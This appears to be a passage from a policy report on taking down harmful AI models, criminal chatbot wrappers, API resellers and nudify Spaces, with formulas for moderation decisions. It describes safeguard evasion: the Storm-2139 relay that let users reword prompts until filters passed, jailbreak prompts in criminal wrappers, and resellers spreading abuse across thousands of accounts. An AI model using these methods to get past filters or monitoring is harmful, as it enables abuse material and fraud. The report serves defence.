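Publicity may also speed up removal. Cetin and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of servers that criminals used to control ZeuS malware. Servers on public lists went down 2.8 times faster than those only a private company knew about. This supports reporting infected files in Hugging Face's public discussions, but not models built for harm, because publicity can advertise them.

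Sometimes the reporter can't lawfully supply the evidence. Possessing sexual images of children can be illegal even for someone who only wants to report them, and Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems give any guidance about this. Someone who finds a model for making such images should send its address to the police or a child-protection hotline and should not run the model to get evidence.

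### Complaints about harmless pages

In 2003, three Oxford researchers tested whether internet providers check complaints before acting on them. They put part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* on two websites, one with a large British provider and one with a large American one. The text was out of copyright, since Mill had been dead for 130 years. They then complained on behalf of a made-up John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation that the pages infringed its copyright.

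The British provider removed the page almost at once, according to one of the researchers (Ahlert, 2004, *How Liberty was lost on the internet*), while the American provider replied with detailed questions. The researchers attributed the difference to American law, which required complainants to declare that they were acting in good faith, but two providers are too few to separate the effect of the law from the companies' habits. The campaigner Sjoera Nas adds in *The Multatuli Project* (2004) that nothing suggested the American provider had looked at the page either. It might also have removed the text if the researchers had been willing to sign a false declaration.

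Nas's organisation, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, repeated the test with ten providers in 2004. It used an 1871 essay by Multatuli, a famous Dutch author who died in 1887, with a line at the bottom stating that the text was in the public domain. The group then complained from a Hotmail address, posing as a lawyer. Seven of the ten providers removed the essay.

Most of the removals came within three days of the complaint that prompted them. Yourhosting took three hours and told its customer that the infringement was a fact. Tiscali took a day. Two other providers sent the lawyer a questionnaire, then accepted his claim when he repeated it without support. iFast sent him the customer's address, telephone number and year of birth, which he had not asked for. Wanadoo forgot to act on the first complaint and removed the page only after another one ten days later.

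Only one of the ten providers, XS4ALL, made its decision by reading the page. It noticed that the copyright had expired and left the essay up, though it had ignored the first two e-mails. Two other providers also left the essay up. Freeler never dealt with the complaint, and UPC distrusted the Hotmail address and asked for proof that the society existed.

The test probably overstates how often a false complaint succeeds, because the invented customer never replied to the providers, and a real author would often have objected. But false complaints can still work, at least for a while. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* describes how an article about a marketing firm briefly disappeared after a bogus copyright notice.

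A fast response is therefore not always a good sign. Yourhosting would have ranked first in any comparison of takedown speed, but its takedown was a mistake. A host that publishes its response times should also publish how many of its removals it later reversed.

### Disabling a model while someone checks

A host can temporarily disable a reported model, as PyPI does when it quarantines a package. This limits the harm from both leaving a malicious model up and taking down a legitimate one, especially if the host lets the uploader reply. Whether to do this before anyone has checked the report depends on how likely the report is to be right and how much harm each mistake would do.

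Let p be the probability that the report is right, h the harm that a malicious model does in an hour, and c the cost of blocking a harmless model for an hour. If the review takes T hours:

expected harm from leaving the model up = p × h × T

expected cost of disabling it = (1 − p) × c × T

Disabling first is better when the harm is greater than the cost, which works out as

p > c / (c + h)

Suppose an infected file does ten times as much harm in an hour as a mistaken block. The host should then disable a reported file if the report has more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being right. If an abliterated model does only a quarter as much harm in an hour as a mistaken block, the threshold is 80%. Review time doesn't affect these thresholds, so a slow host should disable the same models as a fast one, though its mistakes will do more harm.

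These ratios are invented, and the formula treats p as fixed. If dishonest people learn that a host disables models on weak evidence, they will send more false reports and p will fall. Hugging Face requires complainants to confirm that they are telling the truth, but that would have done little to stop the fictional Dutch lawyer. Tracking which accounts have sent false reports would probably help more. So would a quick look at the reported page, since the Dutch providers needed only to read the last line to see that the complaint was false.

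Hugging Face has temporarily disabled a Space at least once. In no-mad, *Illegal or restricted content*, a member of staff told a Space's owner that a private report had led the company to images in the Space's public gallery that broke the rules. Visitors could no longer use the Space, but the owner could still edit it. The company restored the Space after the owner removed the gallery and asked for access to be restored. In another case, no-mad wrote to a Space's owner after several reports and asked for safeguards before taking any action.

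The second approach gives an honest owner time to fix the problem without interrupting service, but people can keep misusing the Space until then. Disabling the Space first is clearly better when visitors are using it to undress people in photographs, because a few days of lost service does less harm than pictures that nobody can undo.

A right of reply can also keep a model offline for too long. If an uploader contests a copyright claim, the model may stay down for 14 business days, almost three weeks, while the claimant decides whether to sue. A host could avoid this delay by promising to review contested cases within a day or two, which is feasible if only a small share of uploaders object.

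Uploaders who expect to lose may not reply. The host can then leave the model disabled without spending more time on it. Silence doesn't prove guilt, since the uploader may be on holiday, but the files are still there if the uploader turns up a month later with a good explanation.

### One report for several companies

Anyone who finds the same malicious model on three hosts has to report it three times. In 2025, following a workshop the year before, Longpre and others proposed a shared system for reporting AI flaws. Hugging Face researchers were also involved early in this work. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, had already argued for adapting the procedures that software companies use for security holes.

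FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues released in July 2026, is a web form based on this idea. It has up to 30 questions, six of them required. The first questions cover whether harm has already happened, whether someone could exploit the problem deliberately, and whether it involves sexual abuse of children. In that last case, the form directs the reporter to the authorities and does not accept the material. Otherwise, it produces a report in a format that other companies' software can read and suggests who should receive it. The reporter can download the report without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server.

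The designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At its release the system was still a demonstration and, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, could deliver reports to only a few organisations. One recipient is the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established body that helps companies deal with shared security flaws. The center's experts review the reports and contact the affected companies if necessary, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

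In August 2026 an industry group made a somewhat rival proposal for a confidential exchange for security incidents involving AI agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Hugging Face, Nvidia and Cisco were among the companies that led the drafting, and the proposal was open for comment at the time. A confidential channel between companies is of little use to a member of the public who has found a deepfake model.

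With a shared report, Ollama could have learned about its infected copy in November 2026 at the same time as Hugging Face. But the 32 organisations that FLARE-AI's designers consulted did not include Ollama or Civitai. Nobody has measured whether the system makes companies act faster, and Longpre and colleagues list this as future work. A shared report saves the reporter time, but someone at each host still has to read it.

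## Shutting down wrappers and API resellers

People can report a criminal chatbot or a nudify site (a website that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes) to several companies. Unlike a downloaded model, the service has to keep running, so it needs a model, a server, and ways for customers to find it and pay. Different companies usually supply these, and any of them can interrupt the service. How well this works depends on how soon the company notices and how easily the operator can find a replacement supplier.

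### What a wrapper needs

The times in this table are rough estimates, and they start once the company has decided to act.

| What the wrapper needs | Who can cut it off | What that company sees | Time to cut off | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial model | The upstream provider | Prompts, outputs, the account's payment details | Seconds | Minutes with a spare account |
| Web hosting | The hosting company | The public pages and the customer's account | Minutes to hours | Hours |
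| A domain name | The registrar or registry | The name, the buyer's details, the public pages | Minutes to a day | Minutes to buy another, longer to win back visitors |
| A bot account or app listing | Telegram, Apple, Google and similar platforms | The description, complaints, sometimes messages | Minutes | Minutes for a bot, days for an app that needs review |
| A login service | A company whose accounts visitors sign in with | Which site is asking and how many people sign in | Minutes | Hours, by switching to passwords |
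| Payments | Card processors and payment platforms | Amounts, the seller's account, disputed charges | Minutes to days | Weeks for cards, minutes for cryptocurrency |

Most of these suppliers are ordinary businesses with many honest customers. *Malla* (Lin, Liao et al., 2024), the first systematic study of criminal services built on language models, examined how sellers had set them up. A chatbot called BadGPT had its own domain behind Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Customers reached EscapeGPT through an IP address in Switzerland, so there was no domain for a registrar to suspend. XXXGPT, WormGPT and FraudGPT had storefronts that took cryptocurrency through Sellix.io or BTCPay Server. BTCPay Server is free software that sellers can run themselves, so there may be no payment company to complain to.

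Nudify sites buy from the same kinds of company. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication about online deception, examined 85 of them and found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages, and 54 had used Google's sign-in system. Google can often recognize a nudify site by its name without seeing the pictures, because it knows which site each sign-in request comes from.

Losing a supplier can force a site to close permanently. MrDeepFakes, the best-known website for deepfake pornography, closed in May 2025 because of data loss and the withdrawal of a critical service provider, according to its notice. But nudify sites store very little, so they are much easier to move than MrDeepFakes, a large archive that its users had built up over years. Later that year, Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* called nudifiers "as entrenched as ever".

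Regulators can also pressure the operator directly. Digital Watch's *Australia moves to curb nudify tools after eSafety action* reports that a nudify service withdrew from Australia after action by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. eSafety says it is targeting the consumer tools, the models behind them and the platforms that host those models, so that closing one site doesn't just send its customers to another.

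A simple calculation shows why some suppliers matter more than others. Suppose that a supplier takes d hours to notice each new account and the operator then takes r hours to replace it. The service is available for this share of the time:

d / (d + r)

A card processor can disrupt a wrapper more than an AI company can, even if it acts more slowly, because the operator needs longer to replace it. If an AI company takes a day to notice each new account and the operator switches to another in half an hour, the service is up 98% of the time. If the company notices within an hour, that falls to 67%. A card processor might take ten days to notice, but if the operator then needs three weeks to find another, the site can accept cards only 32% of the time.

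Cheap replacements also keep the business profitable. Lin and colleagues found that two cryptocurrency addresses belonging to the original WormGPT received $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023, or about $22 an hour. At that rate, a hypothetical $20 replacement account would pay for itself in under an hour, and a ban every day would barely reduce the profit. Nosyk and colleagues found a similar pattern in phishing domains, where cheap and automated registration attracted criminals and fast suspension did little to deter them. AI companies may therefore achieve more by making new accounts harder to open than by closing old ones a few hours sooner.

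### What the upstream provider can see

A program that uses a commercial model sends a key with every request, and the provider's server checks the key before running the model. Once the provider revokes the key, the next request that uses it fails, so a wrapper with only one key stops working.

The provider is also the only supplier in the table that routinely handles both customers' prompts and the responses they receive, while a hosting company may see no stronger evidence of misuse than a login page.

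Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit against a group that resold stolen access, describes how a large provider uses this information. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which rents out OpenAI's models, runs prompts and outputs through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and can block a request or withhold the answer. A separate system looks for accounts whose requests the classifiers flag often or for serious reasons, and Microsoft's staff can read the flagged material. If they confirm the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension.

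This procedure makes sense for a business that has built a careless app, but the e-mail also gives a criminal time to open another account. The four categories would miss a polite and convincing phishing e-mail, which contains no hate, sex, violence or self-harm. Microsoft had an optional classifier for jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safeguards), which would catch some wrappers.

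Azure stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days so that staff can investigate. Customers with very sensitive data can get permission to switch this off. If a thief steals such a customer's key, Microsoft has no stored prompts to show what the thief did with it.

A provider can detect a wrapper by its hidden prompt. An operator normally sends the same prompt with every customer's request, so a provider that knows the text can search for it across all its accounts and perhaps catch a replacement key on its first use. Lin and colleagues collected 182 different jailbreak prompts from criminal services and free chatbots. Simonovich extracted the hidden instructions from a WormGPT variant built on Grok, and xAI could have searched for that text. The operator can reword the prompt, but then has to test whether the new version still gets past the safeguards, which is more work than pasting in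 a new key.

An operator who runs an open model such as Mixtral avoids all of this. If the operator rents the machine, the hosting company can switch it off but would normally have no reason to read the prompts.

### Criminal chatbots that stayed up

Lin and colleagues searched nine underground markets and forums and found 14 language-model services for sale. The first, CodeGPT, appeared on 12 April 2023. During July and August, the number of listings rose from two to 12.

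They also found 198 free malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two sites where anyone can publish a chatbot built on another company's model. They asked each chatbot for malicious code, phishing e-mails and scam web pages, three times each, and counted it as malicious if at least one answer was usable. Those on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots.

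Researchers obtained nine of the 14 paid services, and four of the nine still worked in March 2024. Nobody appears to have shut down the other five for being criminal. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working when OpenAI retired two old models, DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003, on 4 January 2024. WolfGPT had appeared in July 2023 and Evil-GPT in August, so both lasted about five months. The websites for BadGPT and EscapeGPT went down. EscapeGPT's seller had announced its closure without giving a reason.

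Retiring the two models accidentally tested what happens when an upstream provider cuts off access. Three services failed at once, so they depended on those models. Their sellers could probably have switched to a newer OpenAI model with a little work, but apparently didn't. A seller with more customers to lose might well have done so. Of the 25 original advertisements, 24 were still active, including those for chatbots that no longer worked.

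WormGPT closed after about two months, which its seller blamed on media pressure, but its storefront was still online in June 2024. Lin and colleagues paid for access to WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and never received it, and other buyers reported similar experiences with WormGPT. A live storefront is therefore weak evidence that a harmful service exists, and some takedowns would mainly protect criminals from scams. The Grok and Mixtral variants also kept the WormGPT name in use after the original service closed.

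Most of the free chatbots stayed up for months after they were reported, although they should have been easier to remove. The researchers reported their findings to FlowGPT in October 2023 and to Poe in November. Poe asked for the chatbots' names, and FlowGPT had not replied by the time the paper was submitted. In March 2024, 87 of the 125 chatbots on Poe (70%) and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT (86%) were still available. At that rate, half of those on Poe would be gone about eight months after the report, and half of those on FlowGPT after about two years. The researchers found no clear evidence that their reports had prompted the removals, which may have had other causes.

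XXXGPT's seller used a Poe account to give customers a free sample. Lin and colleagues watched that account from July 2023 to March 2024 and did not see Poe intervene, although its rules forbid such use. In these cases, most of the delay came after detection. Either site could have disabled a chatbot on its own system within minutes of reading the report.

OpenAI and Anthropic made four of the five models behind the free chatbots, but they could do little to help because Poe was, to them, one large and legitimate customer. Revoking its access would have stopped every harmless chatbot along with the malicious ones, so in practice they had to rely on Poe to find the malicious ones.

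### Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' Azure keys to generate prohibited images. An Azure key is a string of 52 random letters and digits, and by default anyone who has it can use the account. An investigation showed that the keys were stolen. Microsoft doesn't know exactly how the thieves got them all, but programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and criminals run software that searches for them.

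Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's complaint, one member's software, de3u, gave users a page where they could type a prompt for OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E. The prompt went to a relay server, which used a stolen key to send it through a Cloudflare connection to an Azure account. Azure generated the picture, and the relay saved a copy on an Amazon cloud server before responding to the user. If a filter rejected a prompt, de3u reported the rejection, so users could try different wordings until one worked. The system could also remove the hidden data that marked a picture as AI-generated.

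Azure therefore saw requests that carried a real customer's key, while the relay hid the people typing the prompts. Revoking the key stops the thieves from using it, but it also harms the victim of the theft, whose software breaks until somebody installs a new key.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late July 2024 | Microsoft discovers the misuse |
| December 2024 | It sues ten unnamed people in Virginia, and the court lets it seize a website central to the operation |
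| January 2025 | The court filings become public |
| 27 February 2025 | Microsoft names four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam |

Microsoft sued about five months after it discovered the misuse. The misuse had started before the discovery, so the service had run for more than five months, and Microsoft says the defendants made thousands of harmful images.

Disabling stolen keys one at a time would not have ended the operation, because the group had taken keys from several customers and some members ran relays to Google's cloud and other companies' models. The lawsuit was slow, but it reached the group's website and members, which another stolen key could not replace.

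It also made the members distrust each other. Microsoft watched them speculate about who the unnamed defendants were, and its lawyers received e-mails from several suspected members who blamed others. One e-mail described a relay with over 3,500 users. Some members published the lawyers' names, personal details and photographs.

Microsoft says the seizure effectively disrupted the group, but it was judging its own lawsuit and did not publish figures for misuse before and after. The seizure couldn't delete copies of de3u, which was available from public code sites and ran without a web server. Those copies are much less dangerous than a downloaded model, because de3u does nothing without a working key and access to an AI company's servers.

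### Resellers with thousands of accounts

A bigger reseller doesn't need any one key. The network Anthropic described in early 2026 ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the traffic Anthropic was looking for with requests from unrelated customers.

Suppose such a network handles a million requests a day and one in a hundred is abusive. Any provider would notice if all 10,000 abusive requests came from one account. If the reseller instead spreads its traffic evenly over 20,000 accounts, each makes 50 requests a day, which looks like an ordinary user, and on average only one abusive request every two days. If the abuse fell on accounts at random, a rule that suspends any account with five or more abusive requests in a day would catch three or four of the 20,000.

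Rules that look at one account at a time are nearly useless against a reseller with a large pool of accounts, so the provider has to find out which accounts belong together. Several hundred accounts might share payment cards or network addresses, or might have opened within the same hour. Once the provider has found the group, it should probably ban all the accounts at once. If it bans them one by one, the reseller can see which accounts survive and copy what they do differently.

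Even then, the provider often can't tell which of the reseller's customers made the abusive requests. Blocking the reseller may cut off hundreds of people who only wanted cheap access, while the abuser moves to another reseller. An open reseller knows its own customers and can attach a code to each one's requests, so the provider can ask it to cut off only the abuser.

The rock-phish gang's phishing sites survived the loss of single machines in much the same way, until somebody suspended the domain name. A reseller's customers also need an address to connect to and somewhere to pay. The upstream provider controls neither, so it has to complain to the companies that do, or sue as Microsoft did. Suspending the address will hurt a reseller less than it hurt rock-phish, because a reseller can post its new address in a chat group and expect paying customers to follow, while somebody who got a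 phishing e-mail had only the link in it.

A reseller that loses access to one model may switch to another without telling its customers. Zhang and colleagues found that shadow APIs sold as Gemini-2.5-flash did poorly on exams, which suggests that some resellers already supply something else under a well-known model's name. A ban by Google might therefore go unnoticed by the people it was meant to affect.

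How well Anthropic's bans work depends mostly on how long a new fraudulent account survives, a figure Anthropic has not published. A reseller with 20,000 accounts that each last a day needs 20,000 replacements a day, which would be expensive even at a dollar each. If the accounts last three months, the reseller needs only about 220 replacements a day.

### Demos on Hugging Face's own servers

A Space is a wrapper that runs on a model host. Hugging Face supplies the server and web address, lists the Space in its search results, and often stores the model as well. Visitors send a photograph and an instruction to Hugging Face's server, which runs the developer's code and returns an image.

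The host can intervene anywhere along that route. It can stop the program, which cuts off every visitor, or put a filter between the model and the visitor, which keeps the Space working for everybody else. People keep the pictures they have already made, but they can't make new ones with that Space. The host has no such control over a model that has been downloaded.

Hugging Face has used this power to disable *Undress_AI*, a Space whose page now shows only a notice that it broke the company's content policy. The Space's name probably made the violation easy to recognize. The notice is undated, so it doesn't show how long the Space ran before it was disabled.

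AI Forensics' audit, published on 28 July 2026, suggests that such interventions were rare compared with the size of the problem. The audit looked for safeguards in the code of nearly 500 Spaces, according to Senator Hassan's letter, all among the most-liked in 14 categories of generative tool. The 3% that screened their output therefore come to about 15. Most of these used a free tool that comes with the image model Stable Diffusion. The tool checks each finished picture for explicit content and returns an error if it finds any.

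The missing filters matter more because seven of the nine leading image-editing models had complied with requests to undress people. To measure what people wanted from such tools, AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of generating an image. The Spaces received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages in a week. A language model sorted the submissions, and the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand.

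| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 100% | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all | 790 |
| Sought to undress or sexualise the person pictured | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeted a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women were the targets of 95% of the requests to undress or sexualise somebody. The figure for minors is a little uncertain. A later technical note, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), puts children at up to 4.5% of cases, or about 49 if that means all submissions. (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery.) Either way, people tried to make sexual images of children around seven times a day, on a handful of new Spaces that nobody had advertised for sexual use.

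AI Forensics calls 73% a lower bound on the share of sexual requests, because Spaces that advertise nudity would attract even more of them. That is reasonable for those Spaces, but the figure may be too high for ordinary ones. To protect privacy, the researchers did not record who sent each request, so they can't tell how many people made the 1,081 submissions. Every request also returned an error message. Someone who badly wants a fake nude may reword his request several times, and each version would have counted as a different submission, while someone who wants to remove a background will probably try another site. It is also unclear how many of the photographs showed real people. The problem would still not be small if the true share were a third of the measured one, since about a quarter of the requests would be sexual.

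The audit also found posts on Hugging Face that compared undressing services by price and how well they preserved the victim's face. Deleting such a post takes seconds and affects no legitimate software.

Politicians reacted quickly. By 30 July, Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, had referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal online content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA capables de créer des images dénudées*). Hassan's letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee, asked Hugging Face what review a Space went through before it became public and who was responsible for preventing misuse: Hugging Face, the Space's operator, the model's developer or any outside service involved.

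Hugging Face reportedly said that some developers had left a gap and that it could not filter the whole platform itself. That leaves most of the filtering to developers, and about 97% of those whose Spaces AI Forensics checked had not done it. The company has been vague about its own efforts before. In 2025 its spokeswoman said that staff were "always working on identifying content" that broke the rules, but she did not answer when asked, for Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn of teenage celebrities?*, whether they searched for it or waited for reports.

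Eight days after its report, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can make fake nudes. The researchers ran it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could. The test has to check for nudity and for whether the person in the original photograph is still recognisable, because, as Bouchaud and Faddoul point out, people also make sexual images with consent. A model that generates a naked stranger instead would not be flagged.

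The test checks pictures, so the host doesn't have to interpret prompts in 33 languages. It should also take little computing time. At five seconds a picture, one graphics processor could test 10,000 Spaces in about 14 hours. Some developers might block only the standard test photograph, but the host could generate a new face for each test.

Since most of the leading models complied, such a test would probably flag many popular Spaces whose developers meant no harm. Deleting them all would be excessive. Hugging Face could instead disable a Space that fails, tell its developer to add an output check, and restore the Space when it passes. The developer would lose a few hours of service, and Hugging Face would not have to filter the whole platform.

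Shutting down a Space leaves the underlying model available for the next wrapper, as The Next Web's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026) points out. The article also gives the counterargument that Hugging Face neither builds these tools nor sells them for undressing people, and that blaming it for what users do would equally condemn GitHub and every cloud company. This is a fairly good defence of storing a general-purpose image editor that somebody might misuse at home, but a much weaker one for a Space, where Hugging Face generates the fake nude on its own computers and could check the picture before sending it.

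## Mirrors, re-uploads and moves to other hosts

Deleting a model from one host does little if people can download the same file from another. Copies can appear before or after a removal, and the people who make them often have no connection to the original uploader.

Copying a model isn't suspicious in itself. A Hugging Face repository called *Comic text model mirror* keeps exact copies of other people's models so that a piece of software will still work if the originals disappear. People who archive deepfake models use the same method.

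### How many harmful models have copies

The broadest figures on copying come from Wang and colleagues' survey of eight hosts. They searched for 99 terms taken from the rules of seven hosts (the eighth, CivArchive, publishes none) and found 42,906 candidate models. They used GPT-5 to select the 28,948 that clearly make images from text, and counted 23,947 of those as harmful.

Two experts checked 500 models from each step. GPT-5 had found about 90% of the image generators, and every model it accepted was an image generator. It made more mistakes when judging harm. For example, one maker had warned people not to use a model for political manipulation, and GPT-5 misclassified the warning as an advertisement.

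About 38% of the 23,947 models reproduce cartoon characters or other protected material. A model can be in several categories. The largest subcategory, with 17,499 models, is sexualised poses, which only three of the seven hosts restrict. More models put minors in sexual contexts (1,105) than reproduce the likenesses of real people (935). The study doesn't give separate copying rates for these groups, so its totals mostly describe pornography and fan art.

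Wang and colleagues report that hosts had copied 40.76% of the models from elsewhere. This figure depends heavily on CivArchive, a site that catalogues other hosts' models, including deleted ones.

| Host | Models in the study | Labelled as copied from another host | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivArchive | 8,318 | 8,318 | 100% |
| SeaArt | 806 | 750 | 93% |
| TensorArt | 781 | 305 | 39% |
| LiblibAI | 1,708 | 387 | 23% |
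| Civitai, Hugging Face, Shakker and ModelScope | 12,334 | 0 | 0% |

Without CivArchive, the share is about 9%. That is probably too low, because Hugging Face stores thousands of copies without labeling them.

CivArchive mainly provides descriptions and links, so an entry there doesn't guarantee that a spare copy exists. About 69% of its entries have a direct download link, but most of those link to Civitai's own files, which can't be downloaded once Civitai deletes them. A quarter of all entries link to a more durable copy on Hugging Face.

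The study found 997 models that Civitai had removed but that were still available through CivArchive, where they make up 11.99% of entries. The share of Civitai's removed models that are still available is a different figure, and calculating it would require the total number of models Civitai had removed.

About one in ten of the models of real people that Civitai deleted after its May 2025 ban had a known copy on Hugging Face two months later. This is a rough estimate based on 404 Media's reporting of at least 50,000 deletions and about 5,000 re-uploads. The true survival rate must be higher, since some copies were probably on other sites or private computers and volunteers were still uploading. The volunteers presumably saved popular models first, so the surviving tenth could meet much more than a tenth of the demand.

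Some makers prepare for their models to be removed. Wang and colleagues found 2,093 models, about 9% of the total, whose descriptions link to models on other hosts, usually as a second source for the same model. Four makers, by contrast, added a long string of politically sensitive Chinese phrases to the descriptions of 12 models so that automatic moderation on stricter sites might delete unauthorised copies.

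### The day after Civitai changed its rules

On 23 April 2025, Civitai tightened its rules under pressure from payment processors. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the site banned content showing incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. It also made content featuring real people harder to find and stopped people earning money from it.

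Wang and colleagues' study includes more models from that April than from any other month, and 62% of the month's new entries were on CivArchive. Of the CivArchive entries, 78.91% are dated 24 April and came from Civitai. The researchers call this a mass migration.

The timing suggests that the copying was very likely connected to the new rules. One person or a small group probably copied the models with a script, since separate makers are unlikely to have all moved on the same day. "Migration" is the wrong word for this, because an archive copy leaves the original in place and makers kept using Civitai, where the study counted 451 new models in April and 446 in May.

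Those two numbers are weak evidence about how makers reacted. The data run to the end of May 2026, so models that Civitai deleted before the researchers collected them are probably missing. The April rules covered only a few subjects, and most makers of pornographic models had no reason to leave. The figures also don't show whether downloaders switched to CivArchive.

The ban on models of real people came a month later, and this time the archivists had a warning. 404 Media reports that users began organising on Discord earlier in May, when Civitai indicated that more changes were coming. When Civitai announced the ban, it promised the original uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed their models. The archivists sped up, and some shared a program that moved models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches.

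Advance notice is fair to uploaders, who may have no other copy of their work. A host could still stop public downloads on the day of the announcement and let each uploader retrieve their own files. That would have inconvenienced honest uploaders very little and made the archivists' job much harder.

### Where the copies are

CivArchive publishes no takedown procedure, so complaining to it may be pointless. However, its guide tells uploaders to store files mainly on Hugging Face, which does have rules. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived files to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to 424 accounts. At ten minutes per account, one moderator could take a first look at all the accounts in about two weeks.

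Deciding what to delete would take longer. About a third of the repositories hold more than 100 model files. Two of them hold the same 9,982 files, just under Hugging Face's limit of 10,000 per folder, and the study identified only 365 of those files as harmful. Deleting both repositories would also remove thousands of files that nobody has checked.

Hugging Face has tended to delete individual files rather than act against uploaders, even though Transformer found in July 2025 that a few accounts had uploaded much of the celebrity material. One of those accounts mentioned the archive project in its profile.

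The archivists' copies have names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name won't find them. A visitor has to go to the archive's website and enter the model's old name, its old Civitai link or its hash. If the website's index went offline, the files would still exist, but most people would have no practical way to find the one they wanted.

Copies also reach companies that run models for paying customers. Wang and colleagues matched 3,928 entries at Runware and two at Sogni. The matches include 151 models advertised for copying real people and 136 advertised for putting minors in sexual contexts. Customers can use these models without downloading anything, but neither company publishes how often they do.

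These companies can still filter the pictures, but some filters catch much more than others. In a test on six models, the Safety Checker, the free tool used by most of the filtered Spaces in AI Forensics' audit, flagged only 17% of harmful attempts. SteerDiff, a newer method, flagged 96%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Safety Checker, which looks for explicit images, because the test also included prompts about violence, drugs and political misinformation.

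### Matching exact copies

To find exact copies, a host computes each file's SHA-256 hash, a 64-character string that depends only on the file's contents, not its name. When a moderator removes a model, the host saves its hash, searches for the same hash among the files it already stores, and checks every new upload against the saved list.

This takes very little storage or computation. A list of 24,000 hashes takes up less than a megabyte, and Hugging Face doesn't need to calculate them because it keeps each large file's hash in a small pointer file. A volunteer project called SHA-Index already uses these pointers to trace copies across the site without downloading any weights.

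404 Media's reporter found the banned models in much the same way. University of Zurich researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic gave him a spreadsheet of the models Civitai had deleted, including their hashes, and he entered the data into the archive's search page. Hugging Face could have compared the whole spreadsheet with its own records in minutes.

Even an innocent change gives a file a new hash, for example when somebody converts it from pickle to safetensors or quantizes the model.

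| What the uploader does | Same hash? | Similarity of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Renames the file | Yes | 1 |
| Adds a comment inside the file | No | 1 |
| Converts pickle to safetensors | No | 1 |
| Stores each number less precisely | No | Slightly below 1 |
| Blends it equally with an unrelated LoRA | No | About 0.7 |
| Trains a new LoRA on the same photographs | No | Unpredictable |

### Matching altered copies

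The right-hand column compares what two files do to the base model. Let D₁ be the change that a removed LoRA makes to one table of weights, and D₂ the change that a new upload makes to the same table. Multiply each number in D₁ by the number in the same position in D₂ and add up the results. Call this sum ⟨D₁, D₂⟩, and let |D| be the square root of ⟨D, D⟩, which measures the size of a change. Then

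similarity = ⟨D₁, D₂⟩ / (|D₁| × |D₂|)

The result is 1 if the changes are the same and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Making the whole LoRA weaker or stronger doesn't change the result, because the sizes cancel out.

If storing the numbers less precisely adds random errors 5% as large as the change itself, the similarity falls to 1/√(1 + 0.05²), or about 0.999, so the host would still recognise the copy. If the uploader blends the LoRA with an unrelated one of equal size, the similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is still far above what chance would produce in a table with millions of entries.

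For LoRAs the host can take a shortcut. Since D₁ = B₁A₁ and D₂ = B₂A₂,

⟨D₁, D₂⟩ = trace[(B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ)]

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a table's diagonal. With the 4,096-row tables used earlier, both brackets contain tables of only 16 rows and 16 columns. The host needs about two million multiplications and never has to build the full table of 16.8 million numbers. It could compare each new LoRA with thousands of removed ones in seconds or minutes.

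The method works only if both LoRAs fit the same base model. An uploader who knows about it can also keep blending until the similarity drops below the host's cutoff, though the result will probably work less well. LoRAs that teach similar things may resemble each other, so a host should test its cutoff on known copies and send matches to a moderator. Neither method stops somebody from training a new model on the same photographs.

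### Sharing removal lists

Wang and colleagues propose sharing the hashes of removed models. The case for this is strongest for infected files, because hosts have no reason to disagree about removing a Windows trojan.

Models built for harm are more complicated because the hosts' rules differ. 404 Media points out that Hugging Face banned sexual content made without consent but had no rule against copying a real person's likeness as such. A model that Civitai had to remove under its ban might therefore be allowed on Hugging Face. A shared list should give the reason for each removal, and the receiving host should treat a match as a well-supported report. Otherwise one moderator's mistake would get a harmless model deleted everywhere at once.

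Hosts should also keep the list's hashes of banned deepfake models private, because people could use them to find the models on CivArchive, which lets visitors search by hash. A public list is better for infected files, because it lets people check their own computers.

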